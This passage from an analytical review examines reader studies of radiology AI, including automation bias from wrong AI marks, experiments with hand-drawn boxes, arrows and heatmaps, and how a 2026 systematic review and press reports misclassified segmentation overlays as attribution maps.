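A correctly placed mark is useful only if the radiologist has grounds to act on it. In 37 of the 93 correctly marked interval cancers, reviewers judged the screening mammogram normal even in hindsight. Only 25 had an obvious abnormality or a subtle but significant sign. About 40% of all interval cancers in the Norwegian data scored 10, so these 25 represent roughly 8% of the total. Recalling every correctly marked case would in theory prevent about 30% of interval cancers, but a reduction nearer 8% is more realistic if radiologists recall only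 women with these findings.

### Reader studies with the AI switched on and off

AuntMinnie's *ScreenPoint gets FDA nod for Transpara 3D* reports that company research had already linked an earlier version of Transpara to better accuracy on 3D mammograms. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half with cancer, both with and without AI, and also recorded where the readers looked. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* identifies the AI as Transpara 2.1.0.

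The radiologists' AUROC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. They looked longer at the lesions (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and looked directly at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%), but their gaze did not reach the lesions measurably sooner. The benefit may therefore have come from examining suspicious areas more thoroughly rather than finding them faster.

Looking at less of the breast is efficient when the software has marked the cancer, but dangerous when it has missed it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this danger with 10 readers from the British screening programme and a breast product from Lunit. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The team deliberately included many AI errors, with 14 cancers the software had missed and 14 healthy women with false marks.

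| Study and cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues, all cancers | Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Gommers and colleagues, all healthy women | Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, all cancers | Sensitivity | 81% | 75% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, all healthy women | Specificity | 67% | 86% |
| Taib and colleagues, cancers the AI missed | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
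| Taib and colleagues, healthy women with false marks | Specificity | 21% | 39% |

In the Transpara study, neither sensitivity nor specificity changed by a statistically significant amount. Both Lunit studies found significant changes, and in both, readers recalled fewer women when using AI. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers missed many cancers they had previously caught, which is strong evidence that they relied too much on the absence of a mark. A general reluctance to recall in the second round could explain some of these misses, since it would also raise specificity. On the missed cancers, readers made slightly fewer fixations per second with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47).

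Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of cases. After seeing the AI's results, the readers, two per mammogram, withdrew a total of 168 suspicions and added six. About two-thirds of the withdrawals were correct. After the final discussion of difficult cases, the radiologists had missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it.

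The high proportion of cancers may have exaggerated the effects in all three studies. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe estimates that about 0.4% of women in North American screening have cancer and warns that the proportion of cancers affects how readers search. AI misses were also far more common in Taib and colleagues' test than in practice, so their study shows how readers respond when AI misses a cancer but doesn't estimate how many cancers a screening programme would lose.

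All three studies switched the scores on and off together with the marks, so, like the larger MASAI trial, they can't separate the effects of the two. MASAI's radiologists searched each image before seeing its marks, which should have made them less likely to ignore unmarked tissue. But they knew from the start that an examination scored 1 to 7 would have no marks, which could have made them less careful. They found six cancers in 30,464 such examinations, but that count doesn't show whether they were less careful.

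### False marks and false recalls

Readers cleared more healthy women when the software had marked them wrongly, probably because of the score beside each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the British study, shows a normal mammogram with three false marks scoring 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. Readers can take a low score to mean that the software rated the area only mildly suspicious, so a mark can reduce suspicion as well as raise it. False marks still slowed reading, with the median time rising from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

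A radiologist's ability to reject a false mark depends partly on what it covers and whether earlier images are available. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed 120 high-scoring mammograms from women who remained free of cancer for years. About 70% of the areas marked by Lunit's software and by a Norwegian research model were calcifications alone. Two radiologists who knew that none of the women had cancer judged 56 of 60 mammograms negative when they had earlier images for comparison, but only 35 of another 60 when they did not. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' readers had no earlier images, which may have made them depend more on the AI.

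In MASAI, the software gave 7.2% of examinations a risk score of 10, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of women in the AI group, so they did not recall most women with that score. The marks may still have caused false recalls, even though the two groups had nearly equal totals (772 with AI and 765 without). Single reading and low scores should have prevented some false recalls, while the marks and the instruction to recall the highest-risk women could have added about as many.

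## Experiments in which people drew the AI's explanation

Researchers who test real software have to work with whatever errors it makes. Taib and colleagues had to use mammograms that Lunit's product had misread, so they could not show one reader a correct mark and another reader a wrong mark on the same mammogram. Researchers who make up the AI's advice can do this, and any difference in accuracy then comes from the advice rather than from how hard the image is.

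The drawback is that someone has to invent the marks. In the four experiments below, people rather than a network made the boxes, arrows or heatmaps that readers saw.

Two of the four experiments used material from an earlier one, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021). Gaube, Suresh and colleagues worked with a senior radiologist to choose eight chest radiographs and write a correct and a wrong diagnosis for each. They also wrote radiological findings to support each wrong diagnosis, and six more radiologists checked that the advice was plausible. Each of 265 physicians received correct advice on six radiographs and wrong advice on two, assigned at random.

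The images in that experiment had no marks, but the wrong advice still misled many physicians. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of internal and emergency medicine physicians accepted both wrong diagnoses. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist made no significant difference to accuracy. Therefore, in a later study that adds a box to the same advice, not every wrong answer can be attributed to the box.

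### Boxes from a fictional assistant

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University added the boxes. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) summarises their experiment, which included 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Most were still in training. The physicians read the same eight cases with help from "ChestAId", a fictional tool that the team described as performing about as well as experts.

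A physician first opened the radiograph, then saw ChestAId's diagnosis and a confidence level between 65% and 94%. The physician could accept, modify or reject the advice. As in 2021, two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. Half of the possible wrong diagnoses were pneumonia, including one for a patient who had a collapsed lung.

The team randomised physicians to one of two kinds of explanation. A "local explanation" was a labelled box on the radiograph. A "global explanation" was a second radiograph, presented as a typical example of the diagnosis from the AI's training data. Three experienced radiologists produced both kinds, for both correct and wrong advice. They made the boxes tighter when the stated confidence was 80% or more.

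| ChestAId's advice | Physicians' accuracy with a box | Physicians' accuracy with an example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

Boxes had a significant 7.5-point advantage when the advice was correct (p < 0.001). When the advice was wrong, they had a 2.5-point disadvantage that was not significant (p = 0.39), though the team warns that the experiment may have had too few wrong cases to detect an effect. A rough calculation that treats every reading as independent gives a range from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better, so the result does not rule out that boxes make wrong advice noticeably more harmful.

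When the AI's advice was correct, about half of the advantage of boxes over example images from other patients came from two of the eight cases. On a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest), accuracy was 97% with a box and 80% with an example image. On a rib fracture, it was 64% and 46%. Both findings are easy to overlook, and only a box shows the reader where to look. Over the other six cases, the gap shrinks to 3.7 percentage points.

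The experiment had no group that received the advice without an explanation, so the 7.5-point difference could be because the boxes helped people, the example images hindered them, or both.

The 2021 experiment is not a reliable substitute for the missing group because it scored answers differently. It counted any disagreement with wrong advice as correct, whereas Prinster's team required the right diagnosis. A physician who rejected "pneumonia" and wrongly answered "normal" would have been marked correct in 2021 but incorrect by Prinster's team. The 2021 results imply that physicians rejected wrong advice about 44% of the time, well above the 24% and 26% in the table, but because of the scoring difference, this gap is not good evidence that both kinds of explanation made wrong advice more persuasive.

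When the advice was correct, physicians from other specialties were more accurate with boxes than with example images only if ChestAId's stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. Because the tightness of the box changed with the stated confidence, the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Physicians rated the advice about equally useful with either explanation, so their ratings did not reflect the difference in accuracy.

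### "Simple trust"

Physicians who saw boxes also decided faster, spending about 19 seconds on the advice instead of 23. The team combined speed and agreement in a measure called "simple trust". It divides the percentage by which a physician's final answer agreed with the advice, or departed from it, by the seconds spent considering the advice, with departures counted as negative. Full agreement scores 10 after 10 seconds and 2.5 after 40 seconds, while complete rejection after 10 seconds scores −10.

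Boxes raised simple trust, a measure the team describes as roughly "reliance without verification", by an estimated 1.32 points compared with example images (p = 0.048 after correction for multiple comparisons). The increase was almost the same whether the advice was correct (1.37) or wrong (1.32). The team warns that boxes could increase overreliance.

The measure doesn't show whether physicians verified the advice, though. A box shows them where to look, so they can check it quickly, while comparing two radiographs takes longer. They had also already opened the radiograph, so any who had reached the same diagnosis had good reason to agree at once. With wrong advice, accuracy was similar in the two groups, so the higher score probably reflects faster decisions more than additional wrong ones.

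Still, a physician who quickly accepts a wrong diagnosis has not checked it successfully. The team's concern about overreliance is reasonable, but the experiment does not show that boxes made physicians accept more wrong advice than example images did. Recording where the physicians looked after the advice appeared would have helped distinguish quick checking from no checking.

### Arrows on advice that was always correct

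In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues compared advice with and without arrows on the image, a comparison that Prinster's team left out. They used the 2021 radiographs and gave each of 223 physicians four cases with arrows and four without. A co-author who is a senior radiologist drew the arrows, and six other radiologists tested the material beforehand. The advice was labelled as coming from either "CHEST-AI" or "Dr. S. Johnson", both fictitious.

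The analysis covers only six cases. It excludes a normal radiograph, which had nothing for an arrow to mark, and a second case in which a technical fault removed the arrows.

Arrows raised accuracy by 5.66% among internal and emergency medicine physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.41% among radiologists (p = 0.120). The radiologists were already right on most cases, which left little room to improve. They seemed to gain more from the arrows on the hardest case.

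All of the advice was correct. The team counted an answer as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, so a physician who accepted every diagnosis without opening a radiograph would have scored 100%. The gain in accuracy shows that arrows made physicians more likely to agree, but not whether the arrows helped them see the disease or merely persuaded them. Gaube and colleagues deliberately used correct advice to test an ideal case, and they acknowledge that participants would probably also have followed wrong advice.

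Arrows also helped when the advice carried the name of a human radiologist, Dr. Johnson. In the statistical model, they multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.30 under his name, and by what works out to about 1.3 when the advice was labelled as AI. The difference is not significant, and accuracy without arrows was already higher under the AI label. Still, the arrows helped at least as much when they seemed to come from a radiologist, so they are better described as help with finding the disease than as an explanation of how a model works.

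### A heatmap drawn by a radiologist

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), a mammography study, is the experiment that looks most like a test of attribution maps. Ninety-two radiologists graded both breasts on 15 mammograms, making 2,760 decisions on the BI-RADS scale. The suggested category was wrong for eight of the 30 breasts. Six suggestions were off by one category and two by two categories, divided equally between too high and too low. The team told the radiologists that a real AI was supporting them.

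A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, marking the area most likely to be considered pathological. Green meant that the AI predicted no malignant tissue, yellow a low probability of it and red a high probability. This color key makes the heatmaps simulated probability maps. But the paper introduces heatmaps as "saliency maps" that highlight the areas on which an algorithm bases its findings, which would make them simulated attribution maps. Since there was no algorithm, only their description as probability maps can be checked.

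In the first part of the study, one group saw only the suggested category, a second could also open the heatmap, and a third could open both the heatmap and a bar chart of features such as the shape and margin of the lesion. The radiologist had also made up the values in the chart. In the second part, every group had all of these aids, and three of the four groups first watched a video that was positive about AI, negative about it, or both.

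The radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. They all saw the same wrong suggestions on the same breasts, so harder images could explain some of this gap. The chest radiograph experiments avoided this problem by assigning wrong advice at random. Difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the radiologists usually erred in the same direction as the suggestion. When the suggestion was too low, their answer was also too low 73% of the time.

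The size of the radiologists' errors did not differ significantly between the three explanation groups. This is weaker evidence against heatmaps than the study's 2,760 decisions might suggest, because those decisions come from seven groups across both parts of the study, and only three groups tested the explanations. If the groups were similar in size, the comparison involved about 40 radiologists.

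They opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, often before the AI's suggestion. On average, a heatmap was open for 13% of the reading time, or about 10 seconds.

A heatmap of this kind also had little chance of exposing most of the errors, because a lesion is in the same place whether the AI correctly grades it as category 3 or wrongly grades it as category 4. The paper describes no separate method for drawing the maps shown with wrong suggestions, so some of them may have marked the right tissue.

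*Fool Me Once?* (2024) examined this kind of mismatch with 85 doctors and medical students. Each read 80 images, divided between saliency maps, written explanations, both together and no explanation. Whether an explanation helped or harmed them depended on how its correctness compared with that of the AI's answer. A study can miss this effect if it doesn't vary and report the two separately.

### A box only when the AI said "abnormal"

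Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, varied whether a box accompanied the AI's answer. Six radiologists read chest radiographs from 90 patients, half of whom had lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the same images four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then with what they believed were three different AI programs.

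Atalay, a thoracic radiologist, chose the AI's answer for every image and made it wrong for four patients with cancer and eight without. According to the paper, the team used a sham system so that it could control how many errors of each kind the AI made and on which images. The paper does not name the person who drew the boxes or explain how that person chose a location for the eight false alarms, where CT had shown no nodule or mass.

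The team also varied whether radiologists believed the hospital would keep the AI's answer in the patient's file. The table covers only the 12 images that the AI got wrong.

| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI answer deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI answer kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
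| AI answer kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The AI's wrong answers clearly misled the radiologists, with or without boxes. Bernstein and colleagues also conclude that boxes reduced the harm. With boxes, missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04), while the smaller fall in unnecessary scans was not significant (p = 0.19).

But the software drew a box only on images it labeled "abnormal", so none of the four missed cancers had one, and the radiologists cannot have found them by looking inside a box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved effort, leaving the radiologists more attention for images without one. That could be true, but the session with boxes was always last, so the radiologists were also seeing those cancers for the fourth time.

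The sample is also very small. The team excluded one radiologist who suspected that the experiment was about the readers' behaviour. With five radiologists and four images, each percentage in the middle column comes from 20 decisions, and the apparent benefit of boxes amounts to two or three of them. The study is good evidence that a wrong "normal" from the AI can lead a radiologist to miss a cancer, but weak evidence about whether boxes help.

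### What the drawn marks stand for

| Experiment | Mark | Who drew it | Marks on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prinster and colleagues | Box | Three radiologists | Drawn by the same radiologists to accompany a plausible wrong diagnosis |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2023 | Arrows | A senior radiologist | None, because all advice was correct |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Heatmap | A senior radiologist | No separate method described |
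| Bernstein and colleagues | Box | Not stated | A box on false alarms, nothing on missed cancers |

No model produced these marks, so they cannot be faithful or unfaithful to one, as an attribution map can. ChestAId's confidence was a random number, so nobody could test whether its boxes showed the pixels that had raised that confidence. The boxes could only be right or wrong about the patient, like a detector's output. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, describes them that way in RSNA's release: "the AI literally put a box around areas of pneumonia or other abnormalities".

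When the advice was correct, the box also marked the disease more reliably than a working detector would. The radiologist who drew it already knew the diagnosis, and so avoided errors common in Grad-CAM maps, such as missing small nodules, covering half the lung or highlighting the shoulder.

Maps from newer models can be worse. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested several attribution methods on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. On 643 radiographs with radiologists' outlines, no method put more than 22% of the map's total attribution inside the outline. For one model, the radiologist's box contained less of the attribution than comparable boxes that the researchers had shifted or placed at random.

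The advantage of boxes in Prinster's experiment may therefore not hold for attribution maps. It probably depended on the box being in the right place, particularly for the hernia and the rib fracture, and a map that often highlights the wrong place would lose much of that benefit. In a survey of 33 physicians and medical students, reported in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), participants rated a box easier to understand than a heatmap (3.67 against 2.73 out of 5) and rated the heatmap below no explanation (3.24). These ratings are hard to interpret because the example box marked a collapsed lung and the example heatmap marked a different condition, so they may depend on the examples as well as the format.

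A person who draws a wrong mark may not choose an error that software would make. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows two of a detector's own false alarms, in which the software marked unusual but harmless blood vessels that resemble aneurysms. One was a small funnel-shaped bulge, and the other was a short stretch where an artery splits and rejoins. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the false-alarm cases as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it, while the most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. A hand-drawn false box might be easier or harder to reject than these marks, depending on how well it imitates the software's mistakes.

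Simulation is still a reasonable method. It let Prinster's team put right and wrong advice on the same radiograph and measure how much the advice itself changed the answer, whereas Jabbour and colleagues, who used real Grad-CAM maps, could study only the mistakes that their biased models made. *Augmentation or erosion?* correctly describes the limits of simulation when it says that another mammography experiment with a simulated AI measures "the response to purported algorithmic advice and not to a deployed tool".

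These experiments give a hospital that uses a detector good reason to expect that its radiologists will often follow a wrong box when they believe it came from an AI. A hospital considering Grad-CAM would need an experiment that still assigns right and wrong advice at random, but shows one group real Grad-CAM maps, another group drawn boxes and a third group the advice alone.

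## How a 2026 review and press reports classified the maps

Most hospitals will rely on a review or a news report when deciding whether to use heatmaps, rather than read the individual experiments. Either can mislead them if it confuses a detector's output with Grad-CAM.

In May 2026, Ud Din and colleagues published a systematic review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. They classed 37 of the studies as attribution-based. They concluded that clinicians who see attribution maps tend to report better understanding of the AI and more trust in it, but that any effect on diagnostic accuracy is limited or inconclusive.

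The review's totals do not show this contrast clearly. Across all kinds of explanation, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust reported an improvement (73%), as did 23 of the 34 that measured decisions (68%). The second figure also overstates the benefit of explanations, because it counts the neurosurgeon study as a success even though most of that study's gain came from the prediction rather than the map.

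The conclusion depends on the stronger studies. Ud Din and colleagues rated eight of the 51 studies at low risk of bias and automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. In one of the eight, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's outputs, which is a good reason not to treat clinicians' favourable ratings as evidence of benefit.

The team also left the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues out of the main analysis, explaining that people had designed its simulated heatmaps by hand. They mention its results separately.

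They did not make a similar distinction for output overlays. Their categories include attribution-based, example-based and concept-based explanations, but none for a map that a network was trained to produce. They rely mainly on four studies to argue that attribution maps do little to improve decisions, but only two of these, the neurosurgeon and orthopaedist studies, used attribution maps. The other two, an emergency department deployment with 45 physicians and a breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, used segmentation networks.

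### The emergency department map

Ud Din and colleagues write that emergency physicians in a 2020 study saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses. They cite *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, in which Carlile, Hurt and colleagues describe introducing AI software at two Californian hospitals during the first wave of the pandemic.

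The software estimated the probability of consolidation at every pixel and displayed it in colour on a scale from 0% to 100%. It did not use Grad-CAM. To build it, Hurt, Yen and colleagues trained a U-Net on 22,000 chest radiographs from a public collection in which radiologists had drawn boxes around areas of suspected pneumonia (*Augmenting Interpretation of Chest Radiographs With Deep Learning Probability Maps*, 2020). *Augmenting the CXR8 Chest Radiograph Dataset* (2019) describes how six readers each annotated 5,000 images for that collection.

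Hurt and colleagues turned each box into an ellipse of the same width and height, because the corners of a box often cover tissue outside the lungs. For radiographs without pneumonia, the correct map was blank. The software scores the whole image by dividing the finished map into separate regions, averaging the probability within each and taking the highest average. Some versions of Lunit's product also calculate the score from the map.

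The map is therefore an output overlay. Its developers proposed it as an alternative to saliency maps, which they considered unreliable because nothing directs an ordinary classifier to the disease. The review's text calls the map Grad-CAM, but its table of methods does not list the study under Grad-CAM or any other method.

However, the percentages on the map were probably not accurate probabilities. During training, an error on a pneumonia pixel counted ten times as much as an error on any other pixel, which tends to push the estimates up. A pixel coloured for 60% may have had a much lower chance of showing pneumonia.

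### What the emergency physicians reported

The review also wrongly lists the study among those that found no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. Carlile and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They had no control group and did not record what physicians would have diagnosed without the map.

In a short survey, 45 physicians, 24 of them senior and 21 in training, answered three questions about a total of 202 radiographs. In 41 cases (20%), the physician said the map had contributed to a decision. These included 12 decisions about treatment, 11 about further tests and six about the final diagnosis. Several physicians said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of the map and that the patient had tested positive.

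UC Tech News' *AI Enables Rapid COVID-19 Lung Imaging Analysis at UCSD Health* describes one such patient, who had no COVID-19 symptoms and was getting a radiograph for another reason. The software indicated early pneumonia, a radiologist confirmed it, and the patient then tested positive.

None of this shows that the map improved care overall. Physicians could decline the survey, and those with strong opinions of the tool may have been more willing to answer. Respondents may also have misjudged how much it influenced them. But the survey doesn't support the claim that they ignored it.

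Ud Din and colleagues find the supposed lack of change striking because the model was so accurate. Hurt and colleagues' paper reports an accuracy of 81.6%, but the sensitivity of 82.8% and specificity of 72.6% it gives for the 3,684 test images imply an accuracy of about 75%. Fewer than half of the radiographs that the model flagged had pneumonia according to the radiologists' labels, so physicians would have had good reason to disregard many of its alarms.

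### The breast ultrasound experiment

The review's table of methods lists the breast cancer experiment under "Saliency Maps", which it defines as maps of input gradients. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak reported the experiment in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). Their system used a U-Net to outline suspected tumours on breast ultrasound images and a second network to classify each image as healthy, benign or malignant.

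*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a companion paper on the same system, confirms that the segmentation provided the visual cues clinicians saw and adds that the classifier analysed the segmented images. The outline is therefore an output overlay, though it is more closely connected to the score than Annalise's is, because a bad outline could lead the classifier to a wrong answer. It still does not show which features of the segmented image determined that answer.

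The 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, first diagnosed ten images unaided. They then used four versions of the system in a fixed order, with ten images for each. The first version gave only the AI's diagnosis. The second added a probability for each possible diagnosis, the third added the tumour's location, and the fourth marked areas of high and low confidence within that location.

Clinicians were significantly more accurate with every version than without AI. Their estimated accuracy was 73.6% with the diagnosis alone, 74.1% with probabilities added, 66.3% with the tumour's location and 66.8% with the confidence areas. The last two were significantly lower than the first (p = 0.005 and p = 0.009).

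The fall of 7.3 percentage points is only weak evidence that showing the location did harm. With ten images per version, it amounts to less than one image per clinician. A single difficult image, or one more wrong suggestion from the AI, could account for most of it. The paper does not report how many of the AI's suggestions were wrong in each version. Tiredness could also have contributed, because everyone saw the versions in the same order.

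Ud Din and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that more detailed explanations increase acceptance of wrong predictions. However, clinicians' agreement with the AI barely changed when the system added the location, and it fell slightly in the fourth version (p = 0.048). If they agreed about as often but were right less often, then either the AI made more errors on those images or the clinicians became worse at choosing which suggestions to accept, and the outline could have caused only the second. The companion paper reports overreliance but links it to high confidence scores, not to the outlines.

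### The review's conclusion after re-sorting

| Study | Map according to the review | Map according to the researchers | Effect of the map on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad | +0.8 points over the prediction alone, not significant |
| Natali and colleagues | Grad-CAM | Activation maps | No improvement, according to the review |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Saliency map from gradients | U-Net segmentation | −7.3 points compared with the diagnosis alone |
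| Carlile and colleagues | Grad-CAM | U-Net probability map | Not measured |

Moving the last two studies to a separate category would leave two of the four, and only the neurosurgeon study has a low risk of bias. Neither of the remaining studies found that attribution maps clearly improved accuracy, so the review's conclusion about decisions would still hold, but with less evidence. "Inconclusive" would then describe the evidence better than "limited".

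The review's warning about overreliance would lose more support. It cites two studies for the concern that attribution maps lead clinicians to accept wrong predictions. One is the breast ultrasound experiment. In the other, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions, even on cases chosen because the AI had got them wrong. That figure covers every explanation format in the study, so it does not show that attribution maps were responsible.

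Re-sorting the studies would not strengthen the case for output overlays much either. It would add a negative result from the weak ultrasound experiment and a survey with no control group. The detection trials are far better evidence about overlays, but the review's search was not designed to find them because it required a term related to "explainable". The search was therefore likely to find an overlay study only if its authors had described the overlay as an explanation.

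The search also required a term related to surveys or questionnaires, which probably favoured studies of clinicians' opinions. Ud Din and colleagues write that the field has no randomised controlled trials, but they do not cite the randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which estimated a small and uncertain benefit from Grad-CAM maps. That result would support the review's view of accuracy better than either misfiled study does.

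The review's preference for explanations other than attribution maps also calls for caution. It classes a fetal ultrasound system as concept-based and counts in the system's favour that clinicians found its segmentations useful in 72.4% of cases, yet the review counts another segmentation against attribution maps. The strongest study of example-based explanations tested 118 people who were not medical experts. Neither study is a good reason for a radiology department to choose one kind of explanation over another.

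### The Harvard press release

Press coverage has blurred the same distinction. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reprints a Harvard Medical School press release about the 2022 CheXlocalize benchmark, in which attribution maps generally located disease less well than radiologists. It quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research, as saying that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", which is a fair reading of the results.

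The release also claims that clinics with computer-aided detection software, for example for chest X-rays, already rely on its "saliency-map feature" for quality assurance. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* repeats the claim. Neither names a clinic or a product, so it is unclear what the term refers to. It might refer to attribution maps that a clinic computes to check a model's work, in which case the benchmark is a good reason for caution. But most readers would probably take it to mean the marks that the software draws on the image.

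The benchmark tested only attribution maps from classifiers and included no trained localiser or commercial product. Its results apply to a detection product only if the product's marks come from a similar method. Lunit's probability maps, Annalise's outlines and Transpara's lesion marks come from different methods, so the results do not apply to them.

### Errors in both directions

A hospital that misunderstands the release might read that heatmaps perform worse than radiologists and switch off a useful detector's marks in its mammography software. Transpara's marks were usually in the right place on the high-scoring cancers that Koch and colleagues checked, and Grad-CAM's performance on chest radiographs is irrelevant to their accuracy.

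The opposite error is to treat a detector's success as evidence for Grad-CAM. A company could add Grad-CAM to a classifier and cite the MASAI trial to argue that marks on mammograms help radiologists find cancer. But the marks in MASAI came from software that had learned from thousands of cancers with known locations, and the company's classifier might have been trained without any location data.

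The newest classifiers still have this problem. At all three sites that Chapagai and colleagues studied, Grad-CAM's hit rate across all annotated findings was lower for the vision transformer than for the older convolutional network. At the NIH, its hit rate for the transformer was only 0.188. A company that upgraded its classifier could therefore end up with a worse map, and a trial of a detector would not show this.

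Wrongly trusting an attribution map is probably more dangerous for patients than wrongly rejecting a detector. A hospital that rejects a detector loses its benefit, but its radiologists still read the images as before. Radiologists who trust an attribution map may look for disease in the wrong place, or accept a false alarm because the colours fall on the lung.

### What a paper should report about its map

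Ud Din and colleagues warn that uneven reporting makes studies of explanations hard to compare. They could have caught the two misfiled studies using their data form, which had fields for whether each explanation was built into the model or computed afterwards, what labels the model was trained on, and how fine-grained its output was. But their summary of the 51 studies gives only the broad category of explanation, so readers cannot use those details to check how the studies were classified. The team also used an AI model to help extract the data. They checked its work but acknowledge that it may have influenced their interpretations.

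For reviewers to classify a study correctly, the paper should state which network produced the map and whether that network was trained on marked locations or only on image labels. It should also explain how the map relates to the score and whether the colours show fixed values or values rescaled for each image.

Explaining how a map was made and how it relates to the model's score would take a few sentences in the methods section and a phrase in the abstract. Carlile and colleagues mention "heat" maps of pneumonia probability in their abstract, but say only in the methods section that a segmentation network produced them. A reader has to find Hurt and colleagues' earlier paper to learn that the score came from the map. Rezaeian and colleagues name the U-Net in their first paper, but explain only in the companion paper that the classifier worked from the U-Net's segmented images.
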